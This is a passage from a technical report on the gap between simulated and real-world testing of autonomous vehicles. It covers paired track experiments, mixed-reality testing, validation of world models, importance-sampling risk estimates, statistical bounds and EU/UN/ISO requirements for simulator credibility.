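Small cars make it affordable to run many more pairs. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) used a 1:16-scale car on an 11 m indoor track and a simulated copy of both. Each of three neural networks steered using camera images at up to 5 km/h, with no obstacles to avoid. The researchers digitally altered the images during each lap. They added noise, blur, artificial weather and similar effects in 285 pairs of laps, and patterns computed to mislead the network in another 36.

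The noise, blur and weather effects were more harmful to the physical car than to the simulated one. The simulated car stayed on the track in 86 conditions, but the physical car left it in 25 of them (29%), so the simulation gave false confidence in those 25 cases.

The misleading patterns, by contrast, caused 32 of the 36 simulated laps to fail but only 22 of the physical ones, so ten simulated failures were false alarms. The researchers suggest that noise in real images disrupts the patterns, while a simulator's clean images are easier to attack. Some of the failures that developers find with such attacks in simulation will probably not happen on real vehicles.

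The 29% is hard to interpret because Stocco and colleagues trained separate networks for the two settings, so each pair differed in both network and environment. They also applied the same digital fog to both cars, so their results don't show whether simulated fog resembles real fog.

Their most practical result is a way to choose which simulated passes to repeat physically. They ran each network many times on the same image, switching off random parts of the network each time, and measured how much its steering varied. Repeating only the 42 passes with above-median variation would have exposed 21 of the 25 physical failures, compared with about 12 for 42 passes chosen at random. The other four failures were among the 44 skipped passes. The researchers chose this measure after finding that the car's position in the lane was useless for selecting passes on the same data, so steering variation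 may work less well elsewhere.

Both experiments are now dated. The Apollo version was from January 2019, the three networks only did lane keeping, and neither experiment used neural reconstructions or world models.

### When tests disagree with each other

Repeating a simulated test exactly can produce a different result. Fremont's team took four track runs with accurate position logs, entered the actual timings in the simulator, and ran each simulation five times. They compared the car's paths by their largest mismatch. On this measure, a path that is 1 m off at a single point scores 1, as does a path that is 1 s late throughout. The real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11, and the repeated simulations differed from one another by 1.1 to 3.7. The simulator was deterministic, so the variation came from Apollo, the driving software, or from its connection to the simulator.

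A team that runs each case only once can't tell a case that always passes from one that passes 12 times out of 20. Cases with mixed results are worth investigating even without a track test, because the driving software may be too sensitive to small differences in timing.

Simulators can also disagree with each other. Stocco and colleagues cite an earlier comparison that found low agreement between test results in two simulators. Testers can run every test in several simulators and combine the results, but Lambertenghi and colleagues warn in their mapping study that agreement between simulators doesn't establish agreement with reality. Suppose each of two simulators misses a fifth of real failures. Both will miss only 4% if their errors are independent, but they could both miss almost the full 20% if they leave out the same thing, such as reflections from a wet road.

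Open-loop results can also mislead about closed-loop ones. In the small-car experiment, the steering commands in simulation and reality were statistically indistinguishable, but the cars' positions on the track differed for all three networks. Small errors accumulate when a car acts on them. At 50 km/h, a heading error of 1° that lasts 2 s moves the car about half a metre sideways. Studies from 2025 and 2026 also found that open-loop path scores only partly track closed-loop results, as Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues report in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026).

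### A virtual child on a real track

Mixed-reality testing narrows the gap between simulation and real driving by simulating as little as possible. A real car drives on an empty closed track, and a computer inserts virtual road users into its sensor data before the driving software receives it. If the car fails to brake for a virtual child, nobody is hit.

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared this method with three others, again on a small indoor car.

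| Test | Sensor data | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Fully simulated | Synthetic | Simulated |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Synthetic | Real |
| Mixed reality | Real, with virtual objects added | Real |
| Real-world | Real | Real |

Motion-capture cameras measured the car's position 100 times a second, and the simulator placed its virtual camera at the same spot. It rendered only the virtual obstacle and blended it into the real image:

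I = α · I_virtual + (1 − α) · I_real,

where α is 1 for pixels the obstacle covers and 0 for those it leaves untouched. For the depth sensor, the program kept whichever distance was shorter at each pixel, the real or the virtual one.

In hundreds of tests with two driving systems, mixed reality reproduced real failures better than either full simulation or vehicle-in-the-loop testing. Errors in the sensor data also changed the car's behaviour more than errors in how the simulated car moved, which supports using real sensor data wherever possible. However, the obstacles stood still and the depth sensor had a range of only 5 m, so the ranking of test methods may not hold for a full-size car approaching a running child.

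Mixed reality removes much of the gap between simulation and reality because the vehicle, street and light are real, as is the camera noise everywhere except on the inserted object. But the child the detector has to find is still synthetic, and is added after the camera has taken the picture. A black coat at dusk may therefore look less noisy than the street around it, and a raindrop on the lens disappears wherever the child covers it.

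The simulator also needs to handle occlusion. The depth formula hides a virtual child behind a real van because the van is closer. The camera formula contains no distances, so unless the simulator is given the van's position, it will draw the child on top of the van. The data from the two sensors would then conflict in a way that data from real sensors would not.

The virtual child also has to stay in place as the car moves. If hard braking tilts the nose down by 1° and the simulator doesn't account for it, the child shifts by about 9 pixels against the road on the camera assumed earlier. That is more than a quarter of the child's height at 20 m, so the child would seem to sink into the road or float above it during braking, when the detector must still detect them.

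Tests called "mixed reality" may use synthetic sensor data. In *A Mixed-Reality Testbed for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2026), small robots drive around a laboratory while CARLA supplies the camera and lidar data for planning. Because the robots physically move but have a synthetic view of their surroundings, this is closer to vehicle-in-the-loop testing by the table above.

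### Can a world model deliver a verdict?

Engineers can check each part of a physics-based simulator against measurements. A world model instead learns the whole simulation from recordings and generates futures that nobody recorded. Oefinger and colleagues argue that this makes the simulator an untested component, and that its results should not count as safety evidence until it has passed its own tests.

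Their main worry is unusual actions. World models learn mostly from human driving, in which full emergency braking is rare. If the car under test brakes that hard, the model has few examples of what the cameras should see next and has to extrapolate, but the result may still look natural.

They propose a ladder of five levels, which a model has to climb in order.

| Level | What the developer has to show | What a verdict is worth |
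|---|---|---|
| L0: generation quality | The video is realistic and coherent | Nothing |
| L1: action-robust | Different actions lead to correspondingly different futures | Nothing yet |
| L2: envelope-declared | Reactions match reality within stated conditions and a stated run length, and the model refuses anything else | Valid within those limits |
| L3: failure-attributable | Testers can tell the model's failures from the driving system's at and beyond the limits | Still valid only within the limits |
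| L4: verdict-transfer-validated | Results in the model correlate with real results within the limits | Safety evidence within the limits |

The researchers tried the lower levels on two open models, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025. They used 400 clips from nuScenes, 50 for each of eight manoeuvres. Each model generated a video from a commanded path, and a separate network estimated the car's manoeuvre and path from the video.

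| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| FVD (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| FVD variant more sensitive to motion (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Followed the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Ended within 3 m of the commanded endpoint | 8% | 28% |
| Longest tested run with an average error of at most 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

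Vista scored better than Epona on video quality but worse on every measure of whether the car went where it was directed. A team that chose by FVD would have picked the wrong model for closed-loop tests. However, Vista's lead in plain FVD is small, and Epona was slightly ahead on a third L0 score, which compares how realistic the paths are (2.59 against 2.72, where lower is better).

The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the researchers used existing videos for Vista but generated Epona's themselves with an adapter. The network that estimated the paths also had an average error of 0.77 m on real clips, which is too small to explain the 2.2 m difference between the models. However, two models are too few to show how often good video and poor control occur together.

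Both models passed L1, which required them only to follow the commanded manoeuvre more than one time in eight, the rate expected by chance. Vista passed even though two thirds of its videos showed the wrong manoeuvre, according to the estimating network.

The results are worse for the child example. An emergency stop from 50 km/h takes about 2.3 s, including the 0.57 s before braking, so Vista's 1.6 s would end while the car was still moving. Epona's 3.2 s is long enough, but the tolerance of 1.8 m, half the width of an American lane, is too loose for braking. A car at 50 km/h covers 1.8 m in 0.13 s, and braking that much too late would make it hit the child at 19 km/h. Both models were also poor at starting and stopping, which makes them unsuitable for judging an emergency stop.

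Most of the ladder remains untested. At L2, Oefinger and colleagues measured only how long the models followed commands. They did not compare the models' reactions with measured vehicle behaviour or check whether the models could refuse unfamiliar scenes, and they tested nothing at L3 or L4. A model can reach L4 only for conditions where real outcomes are available for comparison.

### When the real half is missing

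Developers cannot run a real-world test with a living child in front of a moving car, a head-on approach at 200 km/h or a tornado. They have to infer whether the simulated result would hold from milder scenarios tested both in simulation and on real vehicles. The theory for making this inference is at an early stage. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, give an example of formal reasoning about how synthetic and real results align, and call it a first step towards statistically defensible claims.

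Inferring from safe tests how a system would perform in a dangerous situation is most reasonable when only the consequences are dangerous and the sensor data are ordinary. For example, a child 20 m away looks much the same from a parked car as from a moving one. A team can record real children from a parked car, at dusk and in rain, and compare detection in those recordings with detection in synthetic images of the same scenes. The team can then use track runs with a dummy to test the effects of braking, motion blur and the dip of the car's nose.

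This split assumes that motion affects the detection of a real child about as much as that of a dummy. The team can measure the effect on the dummy by recording it from both a parked and a moving car. If detection barely changes, it would plausibly barely change for a child too. If it changes a lot, the assumption is less safe, because the size of the effect might depend on clothing or on how the child moves. Lambertenghi and colleagues also caution in their mapping study that components which match reality separately may not do so together, because of timing, feedback and simultaneous errors.

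Extending a trend to harsher conditions is riskier because performance can collapse suddenly. In the French fog chamber, the detector did almost as well at 23 m of visibility as in clear air, but far worse at 10 m. A team that had tested only down to 23 m would have expected little trouble at 10 m.

Speed can cause a similarly abrupt failure. If a lidar scans ten times a second, an oncoming car gets 1.7 m closer between scans at a closing speed of 60 km/h and 5.6 m closer at 200 km/h. Suppose the software recognises a newly detected object in the next scan only if it has moved less than 3 m relative to the sensor. It would then track the car in every mild test but lose it in the dangerous one. A simulator that reproduced the scan timing correctly could reveal this failure, but the mild pairs would not have shown whether the timing was right.

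A team can check its simulator by holding back the harshest case it can stage on a track. It adjusts the simulator using only milder cases, writes down a prediction for the held-back case, and then runs that case on the track. If the prediction fails, there is no good reason to trust the simulator in still harsher conditions. If it succeeds, the team has some evidence that the simulator can be trusted in slightly harsher conditions, but not in far more extreme ones.

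Crashes provide real-world data on a few situations that nobody would stage. The mapping study includes 13 studies on whether simulated crash scenarios are valid, and some of these studies reconstruct real crashes and compare the reconstructions with the originals. If the vehicle recorded its sensor data, engineers can also check whether the detector misses the same object in the recording and in the reconstruction. But if new software brakes earlier than the recorded car did, there is no real data to compare with the simulation from that moment on.

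Engineers can also recreate part of a simulated failure with a real vehicle. If a detector mistakes the dust of a generated tornado for a wall, they can blow dust in front of a parked car and see whether the detector makes the same mistake.

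## Estimating real-world risk from synthetic tests

If a simulated car fails in 103 of 1,000 encounters with a child, a real car may fail at a different rate. The test team picked those encounters because they were difficult, and most real ones are easier. To estimate the real failure rate, the team needs to know how often each kind of encounter happens on the road and how often the simulator gives the wrong result for it.

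### From a count to a rate

The table splits the 1,000 tests into three classes, with invented numbers.

| Conditions | Share of real encounters | Tests | Failures | Failure rate in class | Contribution to the real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry daylight | 95% | 200 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Rain in daylight | 4.9% | 300 | 3 | 1% | 0.049% |
| Rain at dusk | 0.1% | 500 | 100 | 20% | 0.020% |
| All | 100% | 1,000 | 103 | – | 0.069% |

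Each contribution is the class's share of real encounters multiplied by its failure rate. Zhao and colleagues write the sum as

θ = Σᵢ θᵢ · Opᵢ,

where θ is the chance of failure in a randomly chosen real scenario, θᵢ is the failure rate in class i, and Opᵢ is that class's share of real driving. In this example θ is 0.069%, or about one in 1,450. The raw count gives 10.3%, about 150 times as much.

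The weighting also changes which failures matter most. Rain at dusk caused 97% of the failures in the simulator but accounts for only 29% of the estimated risk. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could fix hundreds of these faults without making the product much safer.

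Hand-picked tests can still be better at finding a fault, depending on how common the affected class of encounters is. If a fault causes a failure in 1 of 10,000 real encounters, a team that draws 10,000 test encounters at random has a 37% chance of missing it. The team could instead divide the 10,000 tests equally among 100 classes, only one of which is affected by the fault. If that class makes up 0.1% of real encounters, a tenth of its cases fail, so 100 tests will almost certainly reveal the fault. If it makes up half of real encounters, only 1 in 5,000 of its cases fails, and 100 tests will miss the fault 98% of the time. Zhao and colleagues conclude from examples like these that neither approach is always better at reducing risk.

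The share of real driving that happens in each condition is often hard to obtain. A team can estimate these shares from weather records and fleet logs, but new roads and roadworks change them. If rain at dusk were three times as common as in the table, the estimated failure rate would rise from 0.069% to about 0.11%. Teams also tend to have old tests that they chose for other reasons, and *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that existing test cases often don't follow the distribution of conditions in real use.

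### Importance sampling

The same correction works for individual scenarios, without sorting them into classes. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x on the road, q(x) the probability that the team generates it, and I(x) a marker that is 1 if the system fails and 0 if it passes. The real failure rate is

P = Σ p(x) · I(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · I(x).

The two sums are equal because q cancels out. But the second is an average over scenarios drawn from q, so the team can generate n scenarios in whatever proportions it likes and calculate

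P̂ = (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · I(xᵢ), with w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

In the example, the team used 20%, 30% and 50% of its tests for the three classes. The weights are therefore 0.95/0.20 = 4.75 for dry daylight, 0.049/0.30 = 0.163 for rain in daylight and 0.001/0.50 = 0.002 for rain at dusk. The weighted failures add up to 3 × 0.163 + 100 × 0.002 = 0.69, and dividing by 1,000 tests gives 0.069% again.

Dry daylight has such a large weight that a single failure there would have added 4.75 to the sum and made the estimate nearly eight times as high. By the formula for failure-free miles, 200 dry-daylight tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 1.5%, so the estimate of 0.069% could be far too low. The team moved too many of its tests to dusk and rain. Another 20,000 failure-free tests in dry daylight, which a simulator can run easily, would lower the upper limit on that class's failure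 rate to about 0.015%.

The variance of the estimate shows what a good choice of q looks like:

Var(P̂) = (1/n) · [Σ q(x) · w(x)² · I(x) − P²].

An importance-sampling estimate of P, the probability of failure on the road, would have zero variance if the team generated only failing scenarios, in proportion to their frequency on the road, because every test would then fail with a weight of exactly P. Nobody can do this without already knowing all the failures and their total probability, but a team can get closer by generating more of the scenarios in which it expects failures.

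The first condition is that the generator can produce every scenario that can cause a failure. If it never produces a child with an umbrella, the estimate leaves out failures involving children with umbrellas, no matter how many tests the team runs. The second condition is that the team knows q, at least approximately. Many failure searches never calculate the probability of the tests they choose, so the failures they find can't be weighted. Those failures are only counterexamples, and *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) says of software in general that a counterexample shows that failure is possible, but not whether the failure rate meets a required limit.

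### Crash rates from hostile traffic

The best-known use of importance sampling in this field changes the behaviour of other drivers. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) showed that adding a few hostile manoeuvres to otherwise natural traffic could greatly reduce the test miles needed without biasing the result. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to decide when such manoeuvres should happen.

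Every simulated driver chooses a manoeuvre ten times a second, with probabilities fitted to recordings of real drivers in Michigan. At selected moments, the network raises the probability that one nearby car does something dangerous, such as cutting in. A run's weight is the product of the ratios p/q at each step, where p is the normal probability of the chosen manoeuvre and q is the probability used in the simulation. If the network raises the probability of a cut-in from 0.0001 to 0.1, a run with that cut-in has its weight multiplied by 0.001.

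The network was hard to train because very few events in traffic lead to a crash. The researchers therefore discarded every time step at which the other cars' choices did not affect the danger. In one comparison, this removed 99.3% of the time steps, and the network learned to cause crashes, while ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress.

The next table shows how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

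| Setting | Natural traffic | Learned hostile traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m per test | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the simulated highway, the car crashed in 0.32% of the hostile runs and 0.000016% of the natural ones. In estimating the natural crash rate, each crash in hostile traffic therefore counted, on average, as about one 20,000th of a crash. The track tests used simplified models of natural traffic, which kept the number of laps manageable for a university team, so their larger speed-ups are not directly comparable with the speed-up in the highway simulation.

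None of these tests measured how well the car perceives. On the tracks, a real Lincoln drove among virtual vehicles and received their positions by radio from the simulator, so it did not have to detect them. The researchers also drew the virtual vehicles into the camera images, but the planner used the radio positions. Their traffic models varied vehicle movements and road shape but left out weather. The resulting crash rate is for a car that is always given the position of every other vehicle, and a car that relies on its own sensors could crash more often.

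The researchers also found that the tests underestimated the crash rate when the network collected its own training data. If the network missed a manoeuvre that could easily cause a crash, that manoeuvre never appeared in the data, so the error was never corrected. They solved this by collecting the data with a fixed rule that attempted a dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) later used the same learning method to generate adaptive test environments.

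Feng, Sun and colleagues suggest extending the method to weather by collecting more data on natural conditions. A perception team would then need to know how often rain, low sun, dark coats and dirty lenses occur in the real world, often in combination. Even with perfect frequencies, the weights would correct only for how often the team generated each scene. If the simulated rain is too thin, weighting can't correct the resulting errors.

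### What a million clean simulations prove

Paired tests can put a limit on this error. A real failure happens either in a scenario that also fails in simulation or in one that passes there. The probability that both fail can't exceed the probability that the simulation fails, so

P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(simulation passes and reality fails).

The last term is the rate of false confidence. Let a team run a million simulated tests without a failure, and 300 paired tests without a case of false confidence. Solving the formula for failure-free miles for the failure rate gives an upper bound of 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n) after n clean trials, at confidence c. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses the same bound. At 95% confidence:

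| Evidence | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 simulated tests, no failures | 0.0003% |
| 300 paired tests, no false confidence | 0.99% |
| Real failure rate (the sum) | about 1% |

Reporting only the simulations would give an upper bound of three failures in a million. The evidence supports an upper bound of one in a hundred, more than 3,000 times higher, and another billion simulations would not lower it.

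Confidence in the sum is also lower than 95%. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so there is up to a 10% chance that at least one is wrong, and the joint confidence is at least 90%. This holds even if the two sets of tests are related. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) combines its guarantees by the same rule. For a joint confidence of 95%, the team could use 97.5% for each bound, which would raise the limit to about 1.2%.

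The million simulations add almost nothing here. If nearly every simulated test passes, 300 pairs without false confidence are just 300 real runs without a failure. Those runs alone would bound the real failure rate at 1%, with 95% confidence instead of 90%.

Simulation helps more when it finds failures and predicts them correctly. If 2% of a million simulated tests fail, and the real car fails in 6 of the 300 pairs, each time as predicted, the upper bound on the real failure rate is about 2% + 1% = 3%. The six real failures alone would give a bound of about 3.5% at the same 90% confidence. To reduce the limit on false confidence to 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 pairs with no real failure that the simulator missed. A limit of three in a million would take about a million such pairs, and few teams that could run that many real tests would need the simulator.

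The calculation assumes the team draws both sets of scenarios independently from the encounters the claim covers. Running 300 tests on one wet evening with one dummy would provide much less evidence than 300 independent tests. The software version and simulator settings must also stay the same, and the team can't use pairs already used to tune the simulator. If the pairs include only encounters that are safe to stage, the 1% applies only to those encounters.

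For a rare hazard, a 1% bound on the failure rate can be useful. If a child steps out in rain at dusk once every 10 million miles, the hypothetical frequency used earlier, a 1% failure rate means one failure per billion miles. But a car faces many rare hazards, and a thousand with the same frequency and bound could together cause one failure every million miles. At 90% confidence, up to 100 of those bounds would be wrong on average.

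The same arithmetic can bound the size of an error instead of how often a verdict is wrong. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) applies it to control software. A team records the largest difference between simulated and real motion in N random runs. If N is 300, the team can be 95% confident that at least 99% of further runs will differ by no more than that. For the child example, the team could record how much later the detector finds the dummy in reality than in simulation, and subtract the longest delay from the time available for braking.

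### Comparing overall rates

Zhao and colleagues propose comparing the failure rate estimated from synthetic tests with the rate estimated from real ones, which doesn't require matched pairs. They say a simulator has Risk Estimation Fidelity if the two estimates differ by less than a chosen tolerance, at a chosen confidence level.

In their example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). Allowing for sampling error, they are about 83% confident that the two rates differ by less than 2 percentage points. They require 95% confidence, so the simulator fails. An improved simulator produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.9%) and just passes. They then run 50,000 simulated scenarios and estimate a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from 2.69% to 2.98%.

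That narrow interval applies only to the simulator. The 500 real scenarios are still compatible with a real rate from about 1.8% to 5.0%. Zhao and colleagues say that the team needs other evidence to connect the simulated and real rates, such as the quality of the physical models, and leave the method for combining it to future work. They also warn that a small real sample will usually contain no rare failures, so a simulator that misses the same failures would pass. Their measure gives false confidence no more weight than false alarms.

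### Correcting the average with paired tests

In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) use paired tests to get a more precise estimate of average performance. They start with n scenarios that have both a real result F and a simulated result G, and add k scenarios with only a simulated result G′. The estimate is

μ̂ = (1/n) · Σ (Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + (1/k) · Σ βG′ⱼ.

The number β controls how much influence the simulator has. At β = 0, the estimate is the ordinary average of the real results.

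Suppose the result is the closest distance to another vehicle, and the simulator always overestimates it by 2 m. Both G and G′ are then 2 m too large, and the errors cancel. The remaining difference indicates whether the paired scenarios were typical. In a test at intersections, the 138 real measurements averaged 10.56. The simulated distances were shorter in the 781 extra scenarios than in the paired ones, which suggests that the real sample happened to contain unusually roomy intersections. The method lowered the estimate to 9.59.

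With the best choice of β, the variance is

Var(μ̂) = (Var(F)/n) · [1 − (k/(k + n)) · ρ²],

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. With unlimited simulations, k/(k + n) approaches 1 and the variance falls by a fraction ρ² at most. A correlation of 0.9 allows a reduction of up to 81%, and a correlation of 0.5 only 25%.

The scenarios came from logs of a real car. A neural reconstruction simulator replayed the first 2 s of each and then let the same driving system drive for 8 s. At intersections the correlation was 0.995, so the formula gives

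1 − (781/919) × 0.995² ≈ 0.159,

a reduction of about 84%. Luo and colleagues report 82.9%, the largest of their four results, which range down to 69.5%. The difference arises because the formula assumes that simulated distances vary equally in the paired and the extra scenarios, while the researchers measured the variance of the 781 extra scenarios separately. If it was about 10% larger than in the pairs, that alone would explain the gap.

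At the reported 82.9%, a team would need 138/(1 − 0.829) ≈ 807 real measurements to get the same precision without the simulator. At the formula's 84%, it would need about 870. Either way, the simulator saved more than 600 real measurements, although the estimate still has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.8.

The correlation is probably high partly because the intersections differ from one another. If the nearest vehicle is 3 m away in one scene and 30 m away in another, the simulator will rank the two correctly even if it is half a metre off in both. In another test, on a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07, and the method reduced the variance by 0.3%.

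*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies a similar correction to robots that handle objects. The correction reduced the number of hardware tests needed by at least 20% to 25%, and its confidence intervals are valid even for small samples.

### Using older tests and other places

Pairs aren't always available. A team may have simulations of the current software but real results only for last year's version, or results from another country. *X4Val*, by Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026), trains a neural network on such data to predict the real result f(x) from a description of the scenario, such as a camera image and the car's speed. The estimate is

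μ̂ = (1/m) · Σ f(x′ⱼ) + (1/n) · Σ (Fᵢ − f(xᵢ)).

The first average covers m untested scenarios, and the second corrects the network's errors with n real results. The network can train on biased or outdated data because the second average removes any constant error. But the scenarios in both averages must come from the conditions in which the team will deploy the car, and the network can't train on the same results that correct it. The researchers meet the second requirement by dividing the results into groups and using each group to correct a network trained on the others.

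In one study, a driving system trained in the United States was due to move to Germany. Adding American results and 86,848 untested German scenes to the German test results reduced the variance of the performance estimate by 15% to 20%. This made an estimate from 100 German tests as precise as one from about 118 to 125 German tests alone. In the other study, 1,000 results from each of five earlier versions of the software helped to estimate the performance of the newest version, which had only 200. The variance fell by 38.4%, making the estimate as precise as one from about 325 results for the newest version alone.

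These gains are smaller than Sim2Val's, and neither study measured how a real car drove. The German study was an open-loop test that compared planned paths with recorded ones. The other used closed-loop results from the AlpaSim simulator in place of real-world results. X4Val's only real-world outcomes came from a robot arm that stacked blocks.

### Rare and extreme outcomes

Both methods estimate averages, which can hide rare crashes. If a car keeps 10 m from the nearest vehicle in 999 drives and hits a vehicle in the thousandth, its average closest distance is 9.99 m. Luo, Yang and colleagues state that validation also needs measures of extreme outcomes and tests of known failures, and that *Sim2Val* doesn't address these.

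A team could set F to 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, so that its average is the collision rate. If one in 1,000 real intersection crossings ends in a collision, the simulator has the same rate, and half the real collisions also occur when the same scenarios are simulated, then the correlation between real and simulated outcomes is about 0.5. Even unlimited simulation would then reduce the variance of the estimated real collision rate by only a quarter.

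The small number of pairs is a bigger problem. There is an 87% chance that 138 real runs contain no collision. Every F would then be zero, and the variance formula would give a collision rate of zero with no uncertainty. But 138 collision-free runs rule out only rates above about 2.1%, more than 20 times the true rate in this example.

*Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (2025) estimates how a simulator's error varies between scenarios, not just its average. A team could then state an error limit that holds in, say, 95% of scenarios. The method still requires real results for comparison, and there are few for head-on approaches or running children.

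## What standards and regulators require of virtual tests

Before a manufacturer can sell an automated car in the European Union, an authority has to approve the vehicle type. A manufacturer that relies on simulation has to show the authority why its simulator is credible. These rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers vehicles that drive without supervision in a predefined area, on a fixed route or in a car park.

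On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum voted for similar rules that will reach many more countries. It adopted two versions because its members belong to two overlapping agreements. One version, draft UN Regulation No. 185, falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified those members on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect six months later unless more than a fifth of them object. The other version falls under a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) identifies this version as Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The United States, Canada and China were among the 13 countries that voted for it, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

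| Document | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force since 2022, amended in March 2026 |
| Draft UN Regulation No. 185 | Passed the vote, but cannot take effect before the end of January 2027 |
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Adopted, but binding only through national law |
| ISO 21448, ISO 34502, ISO/PAS 8800, ISO/TS 5083 | Published, voluntary |
| Chinese national standard | Will be mandatory; was going through approval in June 2026 |
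| Euro NCAP protocols | In use for a voluntary safety rating |

### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car is broken, such as a detector missing a child in heavy rain. It sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A child in a yellow coat at noon, detected in time | A child in a black coat at dusk in rain, detected too late |
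| Unknown | An untested scene that the car would handle | An untested scene in which the car would hit someone |

Developers deal with a known hazard by improving the car or by restricting where and when it drives. If a better camera lets the car stop for a child in a black coat, that scenario is no longer hazardous. Unknown hazards have to be found first, and ISO 21448 has a separate clause on how to look for them. The manufacturer sets and justifies the level of remaining risk it will accept.

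Simulation works well for known hazards because a team can write down the conditions and repeat them. It is less useful for unknown ones. A search over rain, light and clothing may find a combination that nobody had considered, but it can't find a hazard that the simulator doesn't model. For example, if the lidar model ignores multiple reflections, simulated runs will never show that a shop window can make the lidar detect a car that isn't there. Finding that hazard requires driving on real streets or a better lidar model.

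ISO 21448 is voluntary, but a manufacturer seeking EU approval still has to deal with much the same hazards, which EU law covers under the name "operational safety". The regulation's definition includes false and missed detections, along with disturbances such as fog, rain, shadows and sunlight.

ISO 34502, also from 2022, offers a more systematic way to look for them. It separates scenarios that disturb perception from those that involve difficult traffic or make the car hard to control. To build a perception-related scenario, a developer starts from how each sensor works and considers what could disturb it in the car (a dirty lens), the surroundings (low sun) and the object to be detected (a black coat). The developer can then combine the disturbance with a movement, such as a child stepping into the road.

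This clearly covers what the sensors receive as well as how road users move. But the framework is meant for limited-access highways, where children rarely step out from behind parked vans. A developer could use the method for city streets but couldn't claim that the standard covers them.

Two newer documents are specifications, which ISO uses for fields that are still changing. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) notes that it guides developers in building a structured safety argument over the system's whole life. It also has a clause on data, which gives a dataset its own requirements, checks and maintenance. A team with a synthetic test set could apply this by stating how many children at dusk the set must contain, checking that they are there, and checking again whenever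 the generator changes.

ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the design, verification and validation of complete driving systems at Levels 3 and 4. At Level 3 a person must be ready to take over on request, while at Level 4 the system needs no such person within its operational design domain. The specification treats simulation as one of several test methods. Both documents offer guidance, so neither sets a pass mark for synthetic images.

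### The EU's credibility assessment

The EU regulation is much more specific about simulators. Its credibility assessment determines which tests a simulator may support and under which conditions. For example, it would determine whether a team may use a simulator to show that its car stops for a child at dusk in rain. The assessment method closely follows earlier UN guidance called the New Assessment/Test Method. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has written technical guidance on the assessment.

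**Intended use.** The team must describe the whole toolchain, the purpose of the test, and what the simulator leaves out. It must also state how accurate the simulator needs to be and justify the difference it will tolerate between simulated and real results. In the example of the child, a 0.1 s error in detection time could determine whether the car stops, while an error in the colour of the sky might not matter.

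The team then rates how critical each tool is, based on how badly people could be hurt if the tool were wrong and how much its results influence the driving system. The child simulator would need a full assessment. For some tools, the assessor may decide whether one is needed, and others need no assessment.

**Model management** means keeping every version of the simulator used to produce approval data, recording what changed between versions, and linking each result to the version that produced it. If the team later finds that the rain in version 12 was too thin, it can tell which results to discard. Without these records, a team that updates its simulator every week could combine results from a dozen versions that each simulate rain differently.

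**Team competence.** The manufacturer has to explain why it trusts the people who validate the simulator and those who run the tests. It must keep records of their training and follow ISO 9001, the quality management standard, or something similar. The regulation appears to bar the authority from substituting its own judgement of the staff for the manufacturer's, so the competence check is probably the weakest part of the assessment.

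**Data.** The team documents the real recordings it used to adjust and validate the simulator, including their quality and coverage. If all the recordings come from dry afternoons, the authority should be able to see that. For a simulator with random elements, the team has to measure how much the results vary and be able to repeat any run exactly. A repeatable simulator may not be enough, because runs in the track experiment with Apollo differed even though the simulator was deterministic.

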